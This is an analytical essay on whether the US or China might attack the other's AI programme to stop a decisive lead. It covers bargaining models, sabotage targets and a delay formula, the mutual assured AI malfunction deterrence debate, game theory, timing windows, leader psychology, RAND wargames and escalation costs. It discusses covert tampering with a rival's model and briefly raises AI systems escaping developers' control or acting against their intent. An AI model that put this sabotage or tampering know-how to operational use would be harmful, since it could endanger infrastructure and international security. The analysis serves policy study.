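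The two also disagree about how much time is left. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On Kreps's timetable, a faster race could shorten the period of uncertainty by a decade or more. On Brundage's, which fits the progress of 2026 better, that period is already short, and governments need the remaining time to set up ways of checking on each other.

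Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. In the bargaining model, a rival with a clearer view is more likely to get a timely warning, and so has a reason to wait. Speed has the opposite effect because it leaves less time between the warning and the shift.

Faster progress has not reliably made AI easier to follow, either. In 2026 it saturated many public tests, and Anthropic withheld evidence partly because it could help others speed up. Kreps may still be right that a faster race can encourage openness, since worry about the pace helped persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their loss records. But she acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secretive could put itself at a disadvantage.

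Openness would not prevent every attack. If it showed beyond doubt that a decisive lead was a year away, uncertainty would no longer hold the rival back. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace then depends on the rising state giving up its build-up under threat. A government can cancel a secret weapons programme with fairly little harm to the rest of its economy, but stopping work on advanced AI would also mean giving up the medicines, software and economic growth the government expects from the same systems.

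## Whether striking first would work

Even leaders certain that a decisive AI lead was coming would need to believe an attack could stop it. Burdette and Demelash, as Clark quotes them, write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought force would prevent the shift without leading to a general war. Whether force would prevent the shift depends mainly on when the attack came and how quickly the front-runner could replace what it lost.

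### Developing first and striking first

A country can gain a great deal from developing a technology first even if its rivals have nothing to gain by attacking it. In 1945 the United States had a large advantage from developing nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union could not have removed that advantage by striking first, because it had no way to bomb the American plants that made the nuclear material.

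Israel's attack in June 1967 shows that a first-strike advantage can exist without a first-developer advantage. Neither side had been first to develop a new weapon, and both flew jets bought abroad. But Israel struck first and destroyed about two-thirds of its opponent's combat aircraft in a day.

The same could happen with AI. A front-runner might have a system that will make it dominant within two years, but keep copies of the system, and the computers to run it, in twenty places, some of them in allied countries. Its rival would have a lot to fear from that dominance but would gain almost nothing by striking. Two other countries might be level in AI, each with all its research at one poorly protected site. A head start of a few months would be worth little to either, but each could cripple the other's research for a year by attacking first.

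The claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate is therefore only half of an argument that rivals will attack.

### How much time an attack would buy

The front-runner's people would still know how to build advanced AI after most attacks, so an attack is more likely to delay the work than to end it. The length of the delay depends on how much of the research stops and how long the front-runner takes to rebuild:

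delay = share of research progress lost × time to rebuild

Suppose the front-runner is a year away from superintelligence, and an attack halves the pace of its research until it finishes rebuilding 18 months later. In those 18 months it makes nine months of progress, and it then needs three more months at full speed. It reaches superintelligence after 21 months instead of 12, so the attack has bought nine months. (The formula holds as long as the front-runner finishes rebuilding before it reaches its goal.)

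| Share of research lost | Time to rebuild | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 months | 3 months |
| Nine-tenths | 6 months | 5.4 months |
| Half | 18 months | 9 months |
| Nine-tenths | 18 months | 16.2 months |

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts sabotage as effective if it slows American AI development by at least six months. Destroying half of something that takes 18 months to replace would meet this standard, but destroying nine-tenths of something that the front-runner can replace in six months would not.

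An attacker also has to compare the delay a strike would cause with how far behind it is. If China were seven months behind, delaying American research by nine months would put it two months ahead, provided its own research continued at full speed. If the United States hit back and delayed Chinese research by nine months too, China would still be seven months behind.

A delay is worth little if the attacker cannot use it. In the bargaining model with a war cost of 2, the declining state can demand 0.4 of the good each year until the balance shifts, and gets nothing afterward. One more year before the shift is therefore worth about 0.4 to it, while catching up permanently is worth about 4. If the shift would also bring a loss of 10, delaying it by a year reduces the present value of that loss to 9.

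Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. But Russia would probably gain less from each delay because it could not use the time to catch up. It would have to keep attacking, or use the time to protect its nuclear forces or negotiate.

### What an attacker could damage

*Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Karl Mueller, RAND, July 2025) classifies the ways states might respond to a race for AGI. It focuses on preventive action, both by a state whose rival seems about to win and by a state that already has AGI and faces a challenge to its dominance.

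Two months later, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorted preventive attacks by their targets, their means, how extreme they are and how easily the victim could tell who was responsible. The means include missile strikes, assassination, sabotage, cyberattacks, coercive threats and psychological warfare. He noted that an attack small or subtle enough to hide may also have limited effects, so an attacker may have to choose between keeping the attack secret and causing the victim a long delay.

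The targets Mueller lists fall into five broad groups, which differ a good deal in how easily a front-runner could replace them.

| Target | How hard to replace | What would limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Very hard, because few companies can make the most advanced chips | Chips already in use would keep working |
| Data centres | Hard, because they are large and expensive | The front-runner could move research to other sites |
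| Power | Depends on the damage | The front-runner could make repairs or use other sources |
| Models | Easy if there are other copies | Destroying one copy would achieve almost nothing |
| People | Hard to replace individually | Many people at several companies have similar knowledge |

Experts disagree about how vulnerable AI development is. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to be easily built underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Burdette and Demelash, as quoted by Clark, conclude that AGI development does not depend on "a few vulnerable and mission-critical nodes".

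Both could be right, because making new chips depends on a handful of factories, while using chips already delivered does not. An attack on chip supply would therefore do the most harm in a long race, where the front-runner needs several more generations of hardware, and little harm to a front-runner a few months from its goal. It would also be an attack on other countries, such as Taiwan, and could cut off the attacker's own chip supply.

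Data centres are a more direct target, but a front-runner could choose which work to give up after an attack. If it used 40 percent of its computing power for research and the rest to serve customers, it could lose half its data centres and keep all its research going by cutting service to customers. To slow the research at all, the attacker would have to destroy more than 60 percent of the computing power or know which sites the research ran on.

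Even if copies of the model survived a strike, the front-runner could still lose the computers needed to run it. A system that does the work of thousands of researchers needs a great many chips, so a copy would be of little use until the front-runner found enough of them. Spreading the chips over many sites would help, and would be easier if training a good model took less computing power than outsiders assume, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. But Delaney expects that moving to underground or widely dispersed computing would be slow and expensive, and might give China a chance to catch up.

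An attacker might also slow the military use of AI without destroying anything. Delaney notes that China could tamper with an American model, or just claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with sensitive tasks. This would slow research less, but a rival mostly fears the military use of an AI lead.

The front-runner can act in advance to reduce the delay an attack would cause. Of the measures Mueller discusses, active defences, concealment, hardening and duplicate sites would reduce the share of research that an attack could stop, while a capacity to rebuild would shorten repairs. He warns that the front-runner would have to pay for most of this up front, and that an attacker could still target whichever weak points remained. He also points out that if an attack costs almost nothing, even a very small chance of success may tempt a rival. This makes repeated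 cyberattacks more likely than a single large strike, even though each would probably cause a shorter delay.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this plan *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. MAIM assumes that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Delaney observes that Hendrycks and colleagues present it both as a prediction of how states will behave and as a policy that governments should strengthen.

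Their argument starts from the fear that one state will gain a decisive advantage, because its rivals could not trust it to leave that advantage unused. The most likely route to such an advantage is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Even allies would have reason to fear a recursion, because the state that started it might lose control of the result.

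Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals could act on these fears because AI laboratories have lax security, exposed data centres and fragile supply chains. Fixing these weaknesses would take so much time and effort that a company that tried would fall behind its competitors. They want states to escalate sabotage gradually, starting with milder steps that signal how seriously they take the danger. MAIM works by stopping the project, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, so they think MAIM can deter even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

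#### Would the threat deter anyone?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected in the month the proposal came out. They argued that even a believable threat might not stop a determined state, because giving up its AI programme would hurt it about as much as having a rival destroy it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also doubted that sabotage would do enough harm to deter. A front-runner that carries on has at least some chance of succeeding, and it can profit from its AI in the meantime.

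Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection, and if rivals threatened sabotage only over recursion (fully autonomous AI research), it would have a reason to choose less dangerous methods. The second point is the stronger reply to the RAND objection. A front-runner that only had to avoid fully autonomous research could keep its data centres and go on selling AI, so it would lose far less by complying than by being sabotaged. But such a threat would do more to change how states race than to stop them from racing, and it would work only if rivals could tell whether the front-runner was complying.

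#### Could sabotage do enough damage?

In RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other's AI programme without nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks a determined China could be somewhat effective without nuclear weapons, partly because computing is so centralised today, but may hold back for fear of escalation.

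The disagreement is easier to settle for short delays than for long ones. Sabotage could plausibly delay a front-runner by weeks or months. Keeping it from superintelligence for years would require destroying most of its computing power and preventing it from rebuilding, which would look much more like a war. MAIM therefore depends on whether a few months would be enough to keep the rivals level.

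#### Are the dangers specific to MAIM?

The RAND researchers also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warned that poor intelligence might lead states to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so threatening to stop it is self-defence. They add that mistaken attacks are a risk in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections and agreed limits they propose would make them less likely.

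This is partly convincing, since states could sabotage each other's AI even if nobody had proposed a doctrine for it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to be more accepting of such sabotage. If leaders saw it as normal, they would expect milder consequences for it, and so might attack on weaker evidence.

#### Would governments act?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. They also doubt that governments would have the foresight to respond aggressively to a rival racing ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive AI development could turn a small lead into a very large one, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement to spy on a rival's technology or prepare to disrupt it. But while these agencies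 routinely prepare attacks, political leaders would decide whether to carry one out.

Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of coming about. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can find each step more likely than not and still think MAIM will probably not happen.

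### Sabotage as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage.

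The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

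Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. With the payoffs above, a country that sabotages gains 1 this year but loses 2 in every later year if the other side stops cooperating, so cooperation can last if both countries value next year at least a third as much as this year.

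Wonder weapons could undo this cooperation by making sabotage more rewarding. If sabotaging a cooperative rival were worth 10 instead of 4, both countries would have to value next year at least about 78 percent as much as this year to keep cooperating. If one successful act of sabotage could bring permanent dominance, the victim would never get a chance to punish it, and the prospect of future cooperation would no longer deter sabotage.

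In the last version, Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and AI systems that do not do what their developers intend. These dangers can make cooperation possible. Suppose they lower each country's payoff by 2 unless both cooperate. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. But if one country expects sabotage, it still does better by sabotaging as well, since it loses 1 instead of 2. Cooperation becomes stable only if each country trusts the other to cooperate.

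The outcome of games like these depends heavily on how effective sabotage is and how much the saboteur loses by it. If sabotage lowered the saboteur's payoff by 2 in the original table, through retaliation or wasted effort, both countries would do better by cooperating whatever the other did. Root's basic result is therefore strongest for cyberattacks that take little effort and that a government expects to get away with, and weakest for missile strikes.

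### When an attack would have to come

There may be a period in which the evidence of a threat is strong enough and an attack could still work. A rival that attacks before then is acting on an unproven threat. It may also destroy computers that would have been obsolete by the time they mattered, and give the front-runner years to rebuild somewhere safer. If the rival waits too long, the front-runner may have many copies of its model, well-protected data centres and AI that is very good at defending both.

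A key assumption behind using force to stop AI, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that states can watch for a certain level of progress and intervene before it is too late. Abecassis doubts that rivals would have time to respond, because a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that with enough transparency states could agree on earlier limits.

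A rival would find it difficult to monitor a front-runner's progress, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues, and recursive self-improvement has no clear starting point. By late 2026 AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, but people were still involved. Delaney notes that a front-runner could expand its computing power and training in small steps, none of which would obviously call for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. They point out that no rival seems to want to test how large a cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response. An ambiguous threat can make a front-runner cautious, but the rival still has to decide when to act without a clear threshold.

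The pace of AI progress affects the length of the interval, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a rival needs four months to notice a recursion and three more to decide on and prepare an attack. The front-runner starts protecting its data centres when the recursion begins and needs 18 months to finish. The rival can then attack from month 7 until month 18, or until the front-runner becomes superintelligent if that happens sooner.

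| Time from recursion to superintelligence | When an attack could work | Length of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Months 7 to 18 | 11 months |
| 1 year | Months 7 to 12 | 5 months |
| 6 months | Never | None |
| 1 month | Never | None |

If progress is slow, the rival has a long time in which to strike but less reason to do so, because it may be able to keep up by copying the front-runner or stealing its models. Delaney thinks the United States might then never gain a decisive advantage. The rival has the strongest mix of motive and opportunity when progress takes between several months and a couple of years.

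Very fast progress would not necessarily make an attack less likely. A rival that expected to have no time to act once a recursion began would have to attack beforehand, on weaker evidence. Mueller's July 2025 paper suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or close the danger is.

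The front-runner could close the interval by protecting itself earlier. If it had started a year before the recursion, it would finish in month 6, before the rival was ready to attack, whatever the pace of AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller favour this kind of resilience, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation and a sign that the front-runner intends to race for dominance. Both effects are plausible. Protection makes a later attack less likely to succeed, but a rival that sees its chance disappearing may attack before the work is finished.

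A front-runner that already has AGI would find it easier to decide when to strike. It would know that the technology works, and it could use its own systems to plan an attack on a rival that had not yet caught up. This may help explain why Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war, though unlikely, would more probably come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from a state trying to prevent one.

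## How confident leaders would be

Leaders have often misjudged their odds and ordered attacks that had little chance of working. To attack a rival's AI, a leader would need to be confident that AI is about to transform the balance of power, that an attack would prevent this, and that the fighting would stay limited.

A rough calculation shows why a leader would need all three beliefs. Suppose a rival's decisive lead in AI would do a country 100 units of harm. Attacking the rival would do the country 5 units of harm, plus another 300 if the attack grew into a wider war. The expected benefit of attacking is 100 multiplied by the chance that the lead is coming and by the chance that an attack would prevent it.

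| Chance that a decisive lead is coming | Chance that an attack would prevent it | Chance that the fighting would stay limited | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 95% | 40 | 20 | Attack |
| 10% | 50% | 95% | 5 | 20 | Wait |
| 80% | 10% | 95% | 8 | 20 | Wait |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 40 | 65 | Wait |

The numbers are invented, but they show that losing any one of the beliefs would change the decision. A leader could be certain that AI will transform power and still see no point in attacking. American officials were in roughly this position from 1952 to 1954, when they expected to lose their nuclear superiority but thought a war would do more harm than good.

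The beliefs also partly conflict. A leader who thinks a rival's AI will soon surpass everything else has reason to doubt that hackers could get past the systems that AI defends. A leader can most easily hold both beliefs by thinking that the AI will soon be very powerful but isn't yet, which is how Japan's leaders saw American power in 1941.

### False optimism

Van Evera defines *false optimism* as leaders exaggerating their chances of winning a war or underestimating its cost. He finds at least some of it before every major war since 1740. In 1914 the German general staff expected to crush France in four weeks and defeat the rest of the opposing alliance within four months. Japan's army boasted in 1937 that it could defeat China in three months with five divisions, and was still fighting there when Japan surrendered in 1945. Before the Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939, commanders warned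 their advance units not to cross Finland's far border into Sweden by mistake, but Finnish forces stopped the units near where they had started.

Leaders have been just as wrong about how large a war would become. Britain expected only a local fight in North America when it went to war with France in 1756, but the war reached the Caribbean, Europe and the Indian Ocean. Mao predicted in October 1950 that the war in Korea would probably be neither large nor long, but by Van Evera's figures it killed 900,000 Chinese.

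Leaders also misjudge how an attack will change the other side. Japan's leaders thought a display of military skill at Pearl Harbor would cow the Americans into a settlement, but it enraged them. A government that sabotaged an American data centre might make the same mistake. Even if it knew how much the United States cared about the data centre before the attack, it could misjudge how much the United States would care afterwards.

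According to Van Evera, tight secrecy and rapid military change encourage false optimism because they make it harder to compare forces. AI development involves a great deal of both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a further problem with cyber operations, which is that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems. Each side could then go to war thinking it had a good chance of winning.

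The historical evidence is weak because Van Evera did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime, and a historian who looks for boastful generals before a war will usually find some. His impression is that states in peacetime more often overrate their opponents than underrate them. In the mid-1950s, for example, Americans feared a "bomber gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. He thinks such pessimism can make states more hostile, but that it increases their caution even more.

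If the leaders of a state that thinks it is falling behind in AI overrate the rival's AI, they will probably also overrate the rival's ability to defend itself and hit back. Exaggerated fear alone may therefore lead them to spend more on their own AI and avoid a fight. The danger of war grows if they also become confident in a particular method of attack, for example because their cyber command reports that it has secretly got inside the rival's data centres.

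### Exaggerated windows

Preventive attackers have usually been too pessimistic about the future as well as too optimistic about the present. Van Evera considers the windows that France saw in 1792 and 1870, the United States in 1812, the Confederacy in 1861 and Germany in 1914 to have been imagined or overrated. The southern states seceded partly because they feared that the North would outgrow them. He suggests that with more time they might have realised that the North would fight to stop them and did not intend to destroy their social order.

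Leaders also overrate the advantage of striking first. Van Evera finds a substantial first-strike advantage in only about four wars: Japan's war with Russia in 1904, China's with the United States in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In other cases, a surprise attack gained little or provoked a response that outweighed the gain.

He calls the origin of these imagined windows an important puzzle. For AI, one likely source is forecasts from those with something to gain, such as a company that wants government money or a military service that wants a larger role.

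### Taking risks to avoid losses

Japan's leaders were not confident of victory in 1941 but gambled on an attack to avoid decline, so false optimism cannot explain attacks like theirs. *Prospect Theory in International Relations* describes an experiment that shows how strongly people can prefer a gamble to a certain loss. Given a choice between losing $3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing $4,000, 92 percent of people took the gamble, even though it loses $3,200 on average. When the same sums were gains, people preferred the certain $3,000, even though the gamble was worth more on average.

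Suppose leaders expect to lose 60 units if they let a rival get ahead in AI. Attacking has a 20 percent chance of preventing any loss and an 80 percent chance of increasing the loss to 80. The average loss from attacking is 64, which is worse than waiting, but leaders who behaved like most people in the experiment would still attack.

But leaders rarely face a choice this clear. As Levy points out, doing nothing is also a gamble, because a declining state does not know how far it will fall or what its rival will do. The experiment also tested individuals, while governments usually decide in groups. The experiment's findings apply best to leaders who think a rival's lead will be permanent, because only those leaders would see waiting as a certain loss. If China's leaders think they may catch up, waiting also gives them a chance of losing nothing.

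Levy also cites findings that people discount future gains more than future losses, and that political leaders tend to take excessive risks to keep the position they already hold. A distant decline may therefore weigh more heavily on leaders than an equally distant benefit, and the front-runner could be more dangerous than the rival. American leaders are used to being ahead and might see equality with China as a loss, while China's leaders have been behind for years and may regard a gap of some months as normal.

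Politicians have good reasons to avoid such gambles. The nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Levy quotes, thought it "most uncharacteristic of politicians" to risk everything now for a highly speculative gain in the distant future. Levy thinks, based on the psychological evidence, that preventive war appeals to leaders more than Brodie supposed. Both may be right about different situations. Leaders who can postpone a problem usually will, but a deadline or crisis can leave them with only bad options.

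### What American and Chinese leaders believe

American leaders speak as if AI will decide which country is most powerful. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. By September 2026, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

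These statements are better evidence of ambition than of readiness to attack. "Winning" could mean selling the most AI, having the strongest armed forces or building superintelligence first. A leader who expects to stay ahead also sees no closing window of opportunity. The danger on the American side would come if leaders stopped expecting to stay ahead but still believed that the winner takes everything.

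The slogan may also affect how China's leaders see their own position. If the American president says that whoever wins AI wins, they have some reason to fear losing. American policy gives them further reason. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a United States effort to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models, and warns that this effort could trigger a conflict. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from it that Washington considers AI more important than an ordinary technology.

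It is much harder to tell what China's leaders believe about AGI. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gained from those technologies mainly by using them widely, and inventing them first brought no permanent dominance. The comparison therefore suits a leader who wants China to adopt AI throughout its economy and is content to follow closely behind the front-runner.

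But Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. Those questions suggest that he expects more from AI than a better internet. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interpreted his presence at the conference in Shanghai that July as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

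One speech to an international audience can support only modest conclusions. Xi was presenting China as a responsible partner in governing AI, and he would have had little reason to announce a race for superintelligence even if he had ordered one. China's behaviour is probably better evidence. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Chinese military's emphasis on integrating AI into its forces also fits a strategy of wide adoption.

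*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that Chinese institutions may act differently from one another, and that China could take a middle path between racing and following in frontier research. Some of its companies could aim for AGI while the government put most of its effort into factories, hospitals and weapons. This would keep China close enough to speed up if its leaders changed their minds.

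This evidence suggests that China's leaders think AI is extremely important, but they show little sign of expecting an American lead to threaten their country's survival. A strategy of following closely makes sense only while China can catch up, so if the gap widened, they might reconsider how dangerous an American lead would be.

### RAND's exercises

Simulations provide some of the most direct evidence on how beliefs about AGI affect decisions. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of them. *"Day After" AGI Games* describes them as preparation for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. One game, Breakwater, deals with instability between the United States and China. In another scenario, AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

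*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants advised the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

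Participants disagreed about what a Chinese lead would mean. Those who thought AGI would bring a lasting "first-mover advantage" (RAND's term) wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also more seriously considered measures that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. Those more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

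The participants' definitions of AGI also affected how much time they thought they had. Two advisers could read the same report and disagree about whether the president had days or years to respond. The participants had to judge whether the claims behind the Chinese timetable and the American company's request were true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

The exercise supports the view that belief in a decisive lead makes people more willing to take risks. But participants who already distrusted China may have been more inclined both to fear its AI and to favour an aggressive response. If so, changing their minds about AGI might not have changed their advice much. An aggressive response also didn't have to mean an attack. Participants often recommended investing more money, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to classified data.

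The scenario also had Americans fearing a Chinese breakthrough, but in late 2026 it is more likely that China would fear an American one. Chinese officials might reason in the same way, but six discussions of American policy cannot show that they would.

### Whether disbelief protects the peace

If believing that AGI would be decisive makes leaders more likely to attack, it might be safer for them not to believe it. Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to governments how much AI may change the world, and perhaps make an attack more likely, or keep quiet and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives.

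Disbelief offers some protection against preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But it warns that this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Leaders might then risk nuclear war to avoid being dominated by a rival, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

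Expert opinion has moved quickly. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts together put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 percent, but many experts now expect AGI within a decade. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders to prepare for sudden events, because ideas that seem unnecessary today may later seem urgent.

Even a visible breakthrough does not convince everyone. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, a prominent military commentator claimed that the same bombs dropped on New York or Chicago might have done little more than break windows over a wide area. Brodie also thought that the American public would support bold action only out of great anger or fright, and that a sudden rise in a rival's strength would not be frightening enough. A breakthrough that came with a cyberattack or a confrontation over Taiwan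 would be more likely to provoke that level of anger or fright.

In the example at the start of this section, the leader who thinks a decisive lead has only a 10 percent chance of coming waits. If a breakthrough raised that estimate above 40 percent, the same leader would attack, provided the other two beliefs stayed the same. But a leader who knew that an attack had only a 10 percent chance of working would wait even if the lead were certain to come.

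Disbelief is therefore an unreliable protection, because it could disappear just when the danger was greatest. Leaders who changed their minds during a crisis would have little time to ask how long a strike would delay the rival or how the rival would respond. It would be safer to explain to them in advance both what AI may be able to do and the limits of a strike. Telling them only that AI could be decisive would encourage the most dangerous of the three beliefs without testing the other two.

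How people describe AI's arrival may also affect how suddenly leaders change their minds. Michael Mazarr of RAND suggests thinking of the transition to superintelligence as many accumulating steps instead of one critical moment. Leaders who saw it that way would have less reason to treat any one announcement as their last chance to act. This would be reassuring only if AI actually progressed in steps that a rival could match.

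### AI as an adviser

Leaders may increasingly ask AI whether an attack would work. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how it could help them in a crisis. In principle, AI could correct some of the errors that have led to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AGI might be less affected than people by emotion and limits on reasoning. Since most preventive wars have turned out badly for the attacker, an AI that judged the odds accurately would usually recommend against starting one.

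Leaders would have trouble knowing whether a model's advice was accurate. If a model gives many forecasts a 90 percent chance, people can check whether about 90 percent of them come true. For attacks on AI programmes, it would take about twenty comparable cases to tell with reasonable confidence whether the model's 90 percent meant 90 or only 70, and no one has carried out even one. A precise figure might still impress a cabinet more than a general's admission that he does not know.

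*Algorithmic Stability*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the concern that defence planners could come to rely on brittle AI recommendations whose reasoning they cannot see. A model may also reflect its builders' assumptions, and an adversary may be able to manipulate it. Different models can also give different advice. When GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis, their results differed strikingly.

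The speed of AI advice could do as much harm as its errors. In the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers found the case for an air attack compelling. They developed the idea of a naval quarantine only on the fourth day, and on the eleventh they saw the potential of a pledge not to invade Cuba, which helped end the crisis. Robert Kennedy later wrote that a decision on the first day might have been "filled with far greater risks". An AI adviser might have found these alternatives within minutes. It might also have produced such a detailed plan for the air attack that nobody kept looking for alternatives.

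AI advice is most likely to improve leaders' judgement if they use it to look for reasons an attack would fail, and if people with different views can question the answers. Even then, the front-runner would benefit more because it would have the best AI, while the state with more reason to fear the future would have to rely on a weaker model to decide whether to attack.

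## What leaders would expect an attack to cost

A leader who is confident that an attack would succeed may still decide against it, because the consequences could be worse than the danger it would remove. The consequences of attacking a rival's AI depend heavily on the method. A failed hack might do the attacker almost no harm, while missile strikes on data centres could lead to nuclear war.

### Five kinds of cost

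| Cost | Open strike | Covert sabotage | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military retaliation | Very likely | Likely only if the victim can identify the attacker | Mixed. Attackers can use malware instead of troops, but a front-runner can hit back with better cyberweapons. |
| Nuclear escalation | A real risk, and by far the worst outcome | A small risk | Raises it if AI speeds up decisions or makes either side doubt its nuclear forces. |
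| Economic damage | Severe, especially if it disrupts chip supplies | Usually limited | Raises it as both economies come to rely on AI. |
| Diplomatic isolation | Likely | Unlikely while the attack stays secret | Mixed. The target looks like civilian research, but other states may fear the front-runner too. |
| Domestic blame | Heavy if the attack goes wrong | Unlikely while the attack stays secret | Raises it, because the public may not see what the attack was for. |

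Japan risked six aircraft carriers to attack Pearl Harbor. An attack on a rival's AI would probably rely on hackers, intelligence agents or missiles, as Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, so the attacker would put few of its own people in danger. To inflict losses in return, the target would have to retaliate against the attacker's own territory, which is more dangerous than fighting its forces on a battlefield.

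Economic damage is harder to avoid. An attack that damaged the few factories able to make advanced chips, or closed the shipping routes around them, would also slow AI development in the attacker's country.

A preventive attacker would also struggle to justify itself abroad. Mueller notes that preventive war is usually illegal, though preemptive war may be legal. A government that bombed a data centre would have to persuade other countries that the data centre had threatened its survival. Some of them might be privately relieved by the attack, since a decisive American or Chinese lead would leave them exposed as well.

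At home, success would be invisible. The public would see the retaliation but not the dominance that the attack had prevented.

### Nuclear risk as a brake

The main reason to expect restraint is that the United States and China both have second-strike forces. If Mazarr of RAND is right, neither could cripple the other's AI programme without nuclear weapons. Even a smaller strike would hit the territory of a nuclear-armed state, whose leaders could not be sure at first what else was coming.

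Nuclear weapons also reduce the reason to attack, since Fearon expects a nuclear-armed state to be able to protect its vital interests even if a rival leads in AI. Unless AI can defeat second-strike forces, nuclear weapons therefore make attacking more dangerous and waiting safer.

This might not be enough to deter an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States knowingly risked nuclear war in October 1962, when it blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island. They think leaders might take such a risk again, especially if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster each time.

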